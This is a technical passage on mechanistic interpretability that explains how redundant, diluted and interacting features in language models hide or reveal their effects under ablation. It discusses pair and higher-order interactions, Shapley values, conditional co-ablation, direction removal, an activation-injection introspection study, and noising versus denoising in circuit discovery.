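The nine features clearly matter as a group, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are redundant, because it has no accuracy figures for removing them one at a time. If one feature accounts for nearly all of the group's effect, removing it alone would bring accuracy close to 18 percent. Accuracy would instead stay near 100 percent after each single removal if the remaining features compensate for the missing one. Hoang and colleagues say only that the result doesn't imply that every feature is individually necessary.

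Measuring accuracy after removing each feature alone wouldn't fully establish whether the features are redundant either. Suppose the right label leads by 5 logits and each of the nine features adds 1 to that lead. Removing any one leaves a lead of 4 and a correct answer, while removing all nine makes the model wrong. The features look redundant when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the logits add exactly. The researcher would need to measure the change in the logits from removing each feature alone and from removing the whole group.

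The ReLU column gives better evidence about incomplete sets. All three SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, and the edit doesn't change the rest of the model. On Word Content, removing nine TopK features nearly destroyed performance, but after removing 25 ReLU features the model was still right three times out of four. Some of the information removed with the TopK set must therefore have survived the ReLU ablation, either in features that the selection rule missed or in the error term, which the researchers kept.

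The selection rule would miss split features. If an SAE divides one function between two features that are each active on half the examples, neither meets the 90 percent threshold, even though at least one of them is active every time. The error term may also hold more in the ReLU SAE, since its training penalty shrinks activations. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that the apparent importance of "the features for this task" depends heavily on which dictionary they come from.

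Even a strong effect from a single ablation could be hard to recognise in these tasks. Hoang and colleagues measured how removing one feature changed the logits in many contexts. Of the 239 features they selected across the four tasks and three SAEs, only three pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Inconsistent effects make sense for a feature that helps copy a word, because the word changes from prompt to prompt. If a researcher averages the change in one fixed token's logit across prompts, the effects may cancel and leave a null result not caused by siblings.

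### How the introspection experiment works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the published case closest to many upstream features driving one downstream feature. The paper studies Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, in an artificial task. The experimenters tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one.

To make an injection, they record the model's activation on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They then multiply the resulting vector by 4 and add it to the residual stream at layer 37. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought in 38 percent of trials. Without an injection, it never did. (These figures cover the model's claim to have noticed something. Naming the right concept is a separate measure.)

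Most of the contribution to detection that the experimenters could locate came from the MLPs. When they replaced the output of the layer-45 MLP with its average from runs without injections, detection fell from 39.0 to 24.2 percent, the largest drop for any layer. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect, and none of the 50 attention heads they tested individually helped to separate detected from undetected concepts. They suggest that either the heads are redundant or the MLPs do the detecting, but tests of single components can't distinguish these explanations.

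The researchers examined the MLPs using transcoders with about 262,000 features for each layer from 38 to 61, or over 6 million features in total. They identified two groups of features.

Gate features push the model towards answering "No". To find them, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by how strongly its decoder vector pushes "Yes" relative to "No", and took the 200 features with the most negative scores. Many are most active without an injection and weaken as the injection grows in either direction. The top-ranked is feature 9959 in layer 45, which normally fires just before emphatic uses of "no".

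Evidence carriers are upstream features that respond to an injection and push gates down. A feature had to meet four conditions to qualify:

- Its activation rises with the strength of the injection.
- Its activation is correlated with whether the model detects the injection.
- Its activation is correlated with whether the model can name the concept when the experimenters make it begin its answer with "Yes".
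- Its decoder vector has a negative dot product with the encoder vectors of the top gates, so it lowers their pre-activations.

This last condition uses the same dot product, $d_A \cdot e_D$, that gives the direct link between an upstream and a downstream feature. About 441,000 features qualified. They are most common in layer 38, right after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

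### Why the gates need upstream features

A gate's pre-activation is a weighted sum. If it read the injection directly, a positive injection would push it one way and a negative one would push it the other. To fall in both cases, it needs help from other features. A made-up example with one direction of injection, of strength $s$, is

$$G = \text{ReLU}\big(5 - \text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(-s)\big)$$

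The gate $G$ is 5 without an injection and 1 at $s = 4$ or $s = -4$. One carrier responds to positive injections and the other to negative ones. The real model has thousands of possible directions, and the experimenters propose that each carrier responds along its own preferred direction. Some of the strongest carriers fit this proposal. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite", and one for astronomical terms responds to "constellations". Others respond to many concepts and normally fire on interjections or informal transitions.

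The two carriers in the formula suppress the same gate, but they are never active together, so they aren't siblings on any input. The same must be true of many of the 441,000.

### What "ablation" does here

In this study, the experimenters ablate a feature by resetting it to its value on the same prompt without an injection, rather than to zero. They make this edit at the last token of the prompt.

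Resetting a carrier to its value without an injection is close to an ordinary ablation. At $s = 4$ in the example, the reset takes the first carrier's activation from 4 to 0, which raises the gate from 1 to 5. Resetting the gate itself also raises it from 1 to 5, which restores its push towards "No", whereas setting it to zero would weaken that push further.

The experimenters ran both resets on 100 randomly chosen concepts, with ten trials each. Resetting fewer than 200 gates cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Resetting carriers in rank order cut it much more gradually, from 38.6 to 13.8 percent once all 441,000 were reset.

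They also measured the main gate's activation on six concepts. At an injection strength of 4, it was about 1,700 to 2,300, and resetting every carrier raised it to about 3,800 to 5,950. Resetting only the top 5 percent of carriers also raised it substantially, while resetting features with weak links to the gate left it near its baseline. The result held both for "trees", which the model detected in 97 percent of trials, and for "monuments", which it never detected. Two other gates behaved the same way.

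### Redundancy or dilution among the carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the carriers a redundant representation in an appendix, but it also says that their individual contributions are diluted. It reports effects only for groups of carriers, so readers can't compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, which would distinguish hiding from dilution.

Detection rates couldn't provide that comparison anyway. All the carriers together lowered detection by 24.8 percentage points, an average of about 0.00006 points each. With 1,000 trials, the measured rate can't change by less than 0.1 points, and it varies randomly by well over 1 point between runs. A single carrier's effect would therefore be undetectable even if it contributed exactly its share and no other feature masked it.

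That average is too low for any one prompt, because most carriers don't respond to most concepts, and resetting a carrier that was inactive both with and without the injection changes nothing. The number of carriers that act together on one prompt is probably far smaller than 441,000, although the paper doesn't report it. Their shares are also unequal. For the second-ranked gate that the experimenters examined closely, the top 20 percent of carriers accounted for most of the increase.

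The gate's activation is better evidence, and it suggests dilution. Hidden inhibition requires a downstream feature at zero, but the main gate was at 1,700 to 2,300, well inside the range where a transcoder feature responds in proportion to its input. If a carrier lowers the gate's pre-activation by 2, resetting that carrier should raise the gate by about 2, regardless of the other carriers. A researcher could measure this small change because activation readings don't have the sampling noise of yes-or-no answers.

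This argument covers only the direct link. A carrier in layer 38 can also activate another in layer 41, so removing the first would also remove part of the second's effect. Their separate effects would then overlap, and removing both would have a smaller effect than the sum of the two. Layer normalisation can have the opposite effect. Hidden inhibition is also possible at stronger injections or in other gates, if the carriers push a gate to zero. Dilution is therefore the best interpretation of the main gate at this strength, but it is not proven.

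Some hiding probably does occur in the final answer. The chance of a "Yes" levels off near 0 and 100 percent, and the 500 concepts are concentrated at these two ends. The model never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90 percent of the time. For a concept like "garlic", which it detected every time, the evidence may far exceed what the model needs, so removing a tenth of it might change nothing. Detection of "monuments" is already at zero, so resetting carriers can't lower it. The average of 38.6 percent combines these cases, and part of the gradual decline may come from concepts crossing their thresholds at different points.

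### What the carrier set leaves out

The 441,000 carriers also don't account for the whole signal. After the experimenters reset all of them, the model still detected 13.8 percent of injections, and it never reported an injection when there was none.

The signal may still get through by several routes. The reset applies only at the last token of the prompt, so carriers at other tokens keep their values. The injected vector remains in the residual stream and reaches later layers without passing through any carrier. The transcoders' error terms also respond to the injection, and the reset does not change them. Attention may contribute too. The experimenters conclude that no individual head is critical but that the attention layers collectively help pass the signal on.

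The reverse test leads to a similar conclusion, because neither group reproduces the full effect. Giving the carriers their injected values in a run without an injection raised detection to only about 10.5 percent, and doing the same with the gates raised it to at most 25.1 percent.

The experimenters found a second route when they trained a fixed vector to improve detection and added it at layer 29. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on new concepts. With the vector added, the main gate was suppressed and most of the measured influence moved to features in layers 58 to 61, so the model can reach "Yes" while relying less on that gate. But this route appeared only after training on the task, so it isn't evidence that a second mechanism was already active in the ordinary runs.

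### Features that favour "Yes"

The experimenters also tested the 200 features that most strongly pushed the model towards "Yes". Resetting them did not meaningfully change detection, and copying their values from injected runs into ordinary runs produced almost no detection.

Because the 200 features were tested together, they can't have hidden one another's effects. Redundant features outside the group could still have hidden them, and so could the choice of reference value. The ranking multiplies a feature's activation by its push towards "Yes", so a feature can score highly even if an injection doesn't change its activation. Resetting such a feature to its value without an injection has no effect. But the injection did activate some of the features, including several that normally fire on exclamations, so the choice of reference value can't explain every case. For those features, the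 result is fairly good evidence that the change in their activation doesn't drive detection, but it leaves open whether their ordinary activation helps the model say "Yes".

The carrier group may be large partly because of how the experiment was done. The concept vectors had an average length of 4,664 before the experimenters multiplied them by 4, and the injection was unrelated to the surrounding text. Such a disturbance could activate many features that ordinary text would never activate together. On normal prompts, far fewer upstream features may suppress a gate at once, and each would then account for a larger share of the suppression.

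## Removing features together

Ablating a single feature leaves the other redundant features in place, so the natural remedy is to ablate several in the same run. This is straightforward when a researcher already knows which features work together, but usually she doesn't, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

### Pairs

Let $E(A)$ be the effect of removing feature A alone, and $E(A,B)$ the effect of removing A and B together. The interaction of the pair is

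$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

For the sigmoid example, this is the 0.645 found earlier. It also equals the increase in one feature's effect when the other is removed, so it is positive when the features mask each other's effects and negative when each has less effect without the other.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured such interactions in the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on prompts that contain three unrelated names. Four of the circuit's heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and rely on nine others that help detect the repetition. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had negative interactions, as expected when one head passes its result to another.

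The backup name movers were less uniform, and the growth in their effect as a group came almost entirely from some of them. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect with or without the name movers, with interactions of at most 0.02. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. Head 11.2 lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after the ablation.

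A researcher can reuse the intact run and the single ablations, but every pair needs its own joint run. A thousand active features form 499,500 pairs. At a tenth of a second per run, testing them all would take almost 14 hours for one prompt. The 441,000 evidence carriers from the introspection experiment form about 97 billion pairs.

### Larger sets

Pairs may not be enough. In the version of the sigmoid example with three siblings, removing one, two or all three lowers $B$ by 0.002, 0.119 or 0.881. The Möbius decomposition divides a joint effect like this one into a part for every subset of the removed features. The part that belongs to a set $T$ is

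$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, E(A)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of features in $T$. For a single feature, this is its single effect, and for two it is the interaction defined above. For three, it is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the pair interactions. The parts always add up to the joint effect.

| Part of the joint effect | Number of parts | Size of each | Total |
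|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 3 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Pair interactions | 3 | 0.114 | 0.343 |
| Three-way interaction | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Joint effect | | | 0.881 |

Testing each of the three features and every pair would account for only 40 percent of their joint effect. The other 60 percent appears only when a researcher removes all three together. A full decomposition needs a run for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and a thousand have about $10^{301}$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods are infeasible for the models researchers most want to study.

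The effects of different components can also cancel. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has been ablated. These heads help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second. Removing more components doesn't always do more damage, so a small effect from a very large ablation is poor evidence that the removed components do little.

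### Shapley values

Researchers often want one number per feature instead of one per subset. The Shapley value, the average over orders of removal described earlier, is one such number:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[E(A \cup \{i\}) - E(A)\big]$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ features, $A$ is the set already removed, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $A$ are removed before feature $i$. In the original sigmoid example, the formula gives each feature 0.439. It splits each interaction in the Möbius decomposition equally among the features involved.

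An exact calculation again needs all $2^n$ subsets. In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) instead measure a random sample of subsets. They fit a simpler function to the results, allowing interactions among at most $k$ features, and calculate the Shapley values from that function. They prove that for $k$ up to 3, fitting it to all subsets with the right weights would give the exact Shapley values. The fitted interactions are less reliable. A function limited to pairs cannot represent the three-way term in the table above, which is the largest part of the joint effect.

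A feature's Shapley value also hides how its effect depends on the others. Three quite different mechanisms can give the same value:

| Mechanism | Effect if removed first | Effect if removed second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature adds its own share | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| Siblings in the sigmoid example | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.439 |
| Both features are needed | 0.878 | 0 | 0.439 |

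One remedy is to look at the individual effects before averaging them. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, add features to a predictive model in many random orders and plot what each one contributes. If two features carry the same information, whichever is added first contributes a lot and the other almost nothing, so the points form an L. If the features are useful only together, the gain comes when the second is added. On a redundant pair in their data, a standard Shapley-based interaction score detected nothing, but the plot showed a clear L. They tested the method only on small synthetic regression problems, not on a language model's internal features.

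Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the average with extremes. They measure what a feature adds when all the others are absent, and the least and the most it adds alongside any combination of the others. The least is its unique contribution. Its redundant contribution is its solo contribution minus the least. Its synergistic contribution, which depends on other features being present, is the most minus its solo contribution. For each sibling in the sigmoid example, 0.117 is unique, 0.645 is redundant and none is synergistic. If both features are needed, the whole 0.878 is synergistic.

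They applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit and ran all 1,024 subsets. The effect of name mover 9.6 on the logit difference ranged from 1.21 in one direction to 0.19 in the other, depending on which other heads were active, and an average would hide that range. These extremes may be overstated, though, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too large. The same pair of heads can also count as redundant in one context and synergistic in another. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their figures for the three name-mover pairs average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) divides effects into the same three parts in a different way and acknowledges that the definition of redundancy is ambiguous.

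### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already knows part of a mechanism doesn't need to search every subset. She can remove the known part and look for components that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Run the model intact and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the known set $S$ and record the new logits.
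4. Keep $S$ ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record the further change.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

If $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating the set $M$, the score of candidate $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

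Each candidate needs two runs of its own, and all candidates share two reference runs. A thousand candidates need 2,002 runs, while testing every pair would take about half a million. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

The second set of ablations is necessary because measurements on the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. The proof uses the backup formula $y = q + (1-q)b$ and adds a unit $n$ that isn't connected to the output. In the intact model, where $q = 1$, $b$ and $n$ both have an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0, and ablating either one doesn't change the output. Any score based only on these three measurements must therefore rate them equally. Once $q$ falls to 0, ablating $b$ lowers the output by 1, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

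The paper also shows that, in the Möbius decomposition, the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one member of $S$. In the example with three siblings, if $S$ contains $a_1$ and $a_2$, the effect of removing $a_3$ grows by 0.759, the sum of two pair interactions of 0.114 each and the three-way interaction of 0.531. The researcher gets this total from two ablations of $a_3$ without measuring each interaction.

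This example also shows that the method isn't specific to backups, because siblings that were active all along also gain importance when their partners are ablated. To tell backups from these siblings, a researcher still has to freeze the candidate at its normal value while ablating $S$.

### How well it works

The main test used GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $S$, and looked for the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. The method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup candidate about 94 percent of the time. The best score using only the intact model was 0.665, from a gradient-based method called AtP*. Ranking the heads by their effects after removing the name movers, without subtracting their original effects, gave 0.758.

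The comparison favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. The theoretical result also does not rule out every other measurement on the intact model. Co-activation reached 0.93, and the proof does not apply to it because it compares a candidate's activity with that of the known set instead of measuring each unit separately.

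To check whether any comparable disturbance would expose the same heads, the experimenters searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage caused, size of logit change, and depth in the model. With these sets as $S$, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

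The experimenters also tested whether the top eight heads contributed to the recovery. After removing the name movers, they froze these eight at their normal outputs, which lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation between runs. Freezing the eight heads selected for the largest effects after the ablation, without the subtraction, lowered it by 0.03.

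Removing components should also affect a circuit as it affects the full model. The experimenters tested this by removing the name movers from the full model and from a circuit in which only selected heads remained active. The circuit's incompleteness is the difference between the two resulting drops in the margin. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.30 when all the documented backups were added, and 0.24 when the method's top eight heads were added instead.

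Ranking by the effect after the ablation scored even better on incompleteness, at 0.18, but the heads it selected matched the documented backups poorly. Removing them along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. A circuit can score well on incompleteness with the wrong heads, so it is best to also test what else the selected heads do.

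Results beyond this circuit are more modest. In eleven of twelve further tests, the scores agreed with an independent measure of repair, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12. On eight other models, heads selected by the method were better than random heads at completing a circuit for repeating earlier text. On five of the eight, they also did better than the next most obvious candidates, the model's remaining heads of that type.

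All of these tests used attention heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 of them, and features are far more numerous. The method also needs a starting set. If two siblings completely mask each other's effects, a search by single ablations discards both, leaving no starting set. The researcher could start from each feature in turn, but that would mean testing all pairs.

### Choosing a group

The simplest way to find candidates for joint removal with less compute is to compare the features' decoder vectors. Two features whose vectors point in nearly the same direction write nearly the same thing into the residual stream, so any later component that responds to one will respond to the other. This comparison should catch many duplicates that an SAE or transcoder has created.

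However, siblings' decoder vectors can point in different directions. Suppose one feature has decoder vector $(1, 0)$, another has $(0, 1)$, and the downstream feature's encoder vector is $(1, 1)$. The two decoder vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is zero, yet each feature adds 1 to the downstream feature's pre-activation when its own activation is 1.

In this case, a researcher can use the weights into a chosen downstream feature $D$. She ranks each upstream feature $A$ by $z_A (d_A \cdot e_D)$, its direct contribution to $D$ on a given prompt, and ablates the largest contributors of the same sign together. The introspection experiment used a similar criterion, counting features as evidence carriers only if they had a negative dot product with the gates. The ranking misses features that influence $D$ through intermediate layers or attention, and the researcher has to know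 which downstream feature she cares about.

Co-activation can be used to look for siblings without first choosing a target. Siblings must be active together on at least one input, so it makes sense to search among features that are. But features may also be active together because they respond to the same input, while contributing to different things or to nothing at all.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested how often groups of co-active heads matter. For each input, he recorded whether each head's largest attention weight was above or below that head's median. He then fitted a statistical model of how strongly each pair of heads is associated after controlling for all the others, and clustered the heads by those strengths. Finally, he ablated one cluster and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

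In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, ablating the selected clusters did more damage than ablating the random sets, on both synthetic and natural text. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, Xu found a cluster with a statistical signal three standard deviations above chance, but ablating it improved the model's predictions. He concludes that clustering can be used to find candidate circuits but not to confirm them. He also used existing labels of what the heads do to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so the successes don't show that clustering works unaided.

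### Removing a direction

A researcher can avoid listing the features in a group by removing the direction they share. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 and $x$ is the residual stream, the edit is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the direction $u$ from the stream sets the amount of $u$ to zero, whatever put it there. Suppose one feature supplies 4 units along $u$, a second feature supplies 3, and the error term supplies 1. Ablating the first feature leaves 4 units, and ablating both leaves 1. Removing the direction leaves none, and the researcher doesn't need to know that the second feature or the error term exists.

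When several units carry the same information, removing one tests whether the model needs that unit, while removing the direction that encodes the information tests whether the model uses it at all. This difference matters for the model in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, where the units are individually redundant but the features they track affect the model's output.

Removing the component along $u$ doesn't show which features contributed to it, and it can remove too much. Feature directions overlap, so an unrelated feature with an activation of 10 and a similarity of 0.1 to $u$ loses 1 unit along $u$. The edit can also remove too little, because later layers may write the same information again and attention may copy it from other tokens. A thorough test therefore repeats the edit at every later layer and every relevant token.

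The test also depends on the choice of direction. It is informative if the researcher takes $u$ from an upstream feature or from a contrast between prompts, then measures how far $D$'s activation falls. If $u$ is instead the direction of $D$'s own encoder vector and the edit is made just before $D$, then $D$'s input from the stream falls to zero by construction. This would happen with any downstream feature, so it is no evidence about the upstream ones.

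### Testing everything left out

The methods so far remove a group to find out whether it matters. A researcher can also keep only the components she believes are sufficient and test whether the model works without the rest. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a strict version of this test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a small language model, rather than its activations, into simple pieces and trained a second network to predict how important each piece is on each token. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, of which around 205 had some importance on an average token.

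Removing all the seemingly unimportant pieces at once can miss pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, including partial ones. Under this rule, both cancelling pieces count as important.

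The rule would also prevent a researcher from dismissing both siblings in the sigmoid example. Removing either one might be tolerable, but one of the permitted combinations removes both and lowers $B$ by 0.878. She could still dismiss one of them, because if she declares $a_1$ important and $a_2$ unimportant, $B$ drops by at most 0.117. Bushnaq and colleagues also train their method to mark as few pieces as possible as important, which rewards leaving out one of two interchangeable pieces. A set of pieces marked important can therefore pass the test and still omit a redundant cause.

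Nobody can run every combination, so they use two kinds of samples. In one, they choose at random how much of each unimportant piece to remove. In the other, they use gradients to search for the most damaging choice. Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Deliberate searches were much more harmful, and the damage, measured as KL divergence from the original model's predictions, grew with the number of search steps:

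| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition fails at 160 steps and beyond, but argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Dilution is one possible reason for the gap between random and deliberate removals. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each shift a logit by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing them all leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by about 0.05. Removing only those that push the logit up lowers it by 5. Researchers who claim that certain features are jointly unimportant should therefore state how they chose the combinations they tested.

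### When the ablation itself does the damage

Removing many features at once may put the model into a state that no text would produce. Its performance would then drop even if the features had nothing to do with the task. The choice of reference value can make this worse. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation inserts an activation that no input produces, which is one reason they use values from a real prompt. But even if each inserted value is ordinary, the combination may still be unusual.

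Researchers usually test for general disruption by comparing the group with random groups that disturb the model equally. Matching the number of components isn't enough, since one group may contain much larger activations or sit in more sensitive layers. The 16 matched sets in *Conditional Co-Ablation* are better controls because they also match the damage and the change in the logits. For features, a researcher could match the layer, the activation strength and the length of the total vector she removes. If removing the matched groups doesn't change $D$ but removing the chosen group does, general disruption is an unlikely explanation. Testing the same ablation on unrelated text also helps, because a group with a specific role should have little effect there.

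The number of control groups also matters. Xu used five per test and expressed the damage in standard deviations of their results. For the same ablation in Pythia 1B, this gave 1.95 standard deviations on the loss and 52.5 on the logit of the correct token. He attributes the difference to later parts of the model that partly compensate for the ablation. That may be right, but a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is unreliable and can be tiny by chance.

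Even with random controls, an ablation reveals little about how a model performs a task that it almost always fails. In Xu's synthetic test of OLMo 1B, ablating a cluster of five heads in the first layer raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets of heads from that layer. But accuracy on the 2,000 examples was only 1 percent (20 correct answers) before the ablation and 0.25 percent (5 correct answers) after it. The ablation clearly disturbed the model, but the result is little evidence of how the model continues a repeated pattern.

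### Idle members of a damaging group

In the same experiment, ablating all 16 heads of that layer raised the loss by 1.78, about the same as ablating the five. The other 11 therefore either contribute nothing or only duplicate what the five do. A researcher who tested only the group of 16 might still credit every head with a share of the increase.

To find idle members of a group, a researcher can run a leave-one-in test, ablating every feature in the group except one. Suppose she has grouped $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the sigmoid example with an unconnected feature $n$. Removing all three lowers $B$ to 0.119. Leaving in $a_1$ or $a_2$ raises $B$ to 0.881, while leaving in $n$ keeps it at 0.119. The test takes one run per member and works well when any one sibling is enough, but it can miss siblings that must act together. If $D$ activates only when at least two of four siblings are active, leaving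 in any one of them does nothing and all four look idle, so the researcher would have to leave in two at a time.

Another approach is to search for a minimal set, a group of features whose removal switches $D$ off, but where restoring any one of them switches $D$ back on. The researcher starts with a group whose removal switches $D$ off and restores its features one by one. She removes a feature again only if restoring it switches $D$ back on. Starting from $a_1$, $a_2$ and $n$, this leaves $a_1$ and $a_2$ as the minimal set. The pair is also the cause under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition.

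Several minimal sets of removals may switch $D$ off. If $D$ needs two of four siblings, the researcher has to remove three, and any three will do. The search finds only one of these sets, so the sibling she happened to restore first looks idle. Repeating the search in different orders gives every sibling a chance to appear in a minimal set, but a truly idle feature never belongs to one.

The search also assumes that ablating a set does at least as much damage as ablating any subset of it. This assumption does not hold for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, where ablating all 144 did less damage than ablating 26 of them. A search that started with all 144 would have begun from the smaller effect, so it is safer to start from several moderately sized groups and compare the sets the search finds from each.

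## Adding a feature instead of removing it

A researcher has to find the whole group of redundant features before she can ablate them together. She can avoid that search by starting from a run with none of the features active and adding them one at a time. In the sigmoid example, $B$ is 0.119 with neither feature active. Adding either one raises it to 0.881, a gain of 0.762, while removing that same feature from the intact run lowers $B$ by only 0.117.

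With two features, adding one raises $B$ by as much as ablating it lowers $B$ once its sibling is gone, since both tests compare $B$ with one feature to $B$ with none. Addition is more useful in larger groups. In a group of three, removing one feature lowers $B$ by 0.002 in the intact run, by 0.117 after one sibling is gone, and by 0.762 only after both are gone. Adding one feature to the empty run raises $B$ by 0.762 in a single step. Testing a thousand candidates therefore takes 1,001 runs, one per feature and one for comparison, and the researcher doesn't have to know which features belong together.

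Adding a feature can also reveal inhibitors that removing one feature at a time misses. For example, $C = \text{ReLU}(1 - 3a_1 - 3a_2)$ is 1 when neither inhibitor is active, and adding either one lowers it to 0. Removing either one from the intact run, where both are active, leaves $C$ at 0. Addition doesn't help with dilution, because adding a diluted feature has as small an effect as removing it.

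### The opposite blind spot

Adding a feature also has a weakness, which appears when the constant in the formula for $B$ changes from −2 to −6. The weights stay the same, but it takes more input to raise $B$.

| Constant | $B$ with neither | $B$ with one | $B$ with both | Gain from adding one | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.762 | 0.117 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
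| −6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.117 | 0.762 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, a researcher who only adds features wrongly discards both features in the bottom row, just as one who only removes features does in the top row.

The top row behaves roughly like an OR gate, the middle row like an ADDER gate and the bottom row like an AND gate. In a real model, the constant stands for all the other input to the downstream feature, which changes with the prompt. For the same two features, either one can therefore be enough on one prompt while both are needed on another.

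### Choosing the run without the feature

In practice, researchers usually run the model on a corrupted prompt to remove the features, then add one back by denoising, which means patching in its value from the clean run. This works only if the corruption switches off every sibling. Suppose the corrupted version of the border-treaty sentence replaces only the geographical words. The political detector stays at 1, so $B$ starts at 0.881. Restoring the geographical detector raises $B$ by just 0.117, the same amount by which ablating it in the clean run would lower $B$.

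Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between the two prompts for exploratory work, partly because denoising is otherwise not very sensitive. This helps with AND gates because a small change leaves the other necessary inputs in place. With OR gates, it can hide a feature's effect because a small change may also leave a sibling feature in place.

They also show that denoising can restore a behaviour without identifying most of the circuit. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value was already computed from clean inputs.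 Likewise, a researcher who restores $B$ recovers the behaviour without learning anything about $a_1$ or $a_2$.

The logit difference can also produce a false positive. A corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so an edit that merely damages the model may improve the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

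### Sorting connections by their response to both tests

Chen and colleagues use the difference between noising and denoising to classify connections. They argue that both methods find every connection of an ADDER gate, but only noising finds every connection of an AND gate, and only denoising finds every connection of an OR gate.

Noising an OR gate fails in the same ways as in the sigmoid example. A method that tests each connection separately drops both inputs, and one that deletes connections as it goes keeps only one. In the corrupted run both inputs are off, so restoring either one switches the gate on and the method keeps both. The reverse holds for an AND gate, where noising either input switches the gate off, but restoring only one does not switch it on.

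Chen and colleagues checked this by extending the two-head toy transformer of Conmy and colleagues to all three gates. They compared ACDC with EAP, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and EdgePruning, which trains a mask over the connections. With noising, all three methods found both heads in the AND and ADDER gates. In the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning found only one head, and EAP found neither. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were reversed.

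Comparing the two circuits gives the type of each connection:

| In the noising circuit? | In the denoising circuit? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

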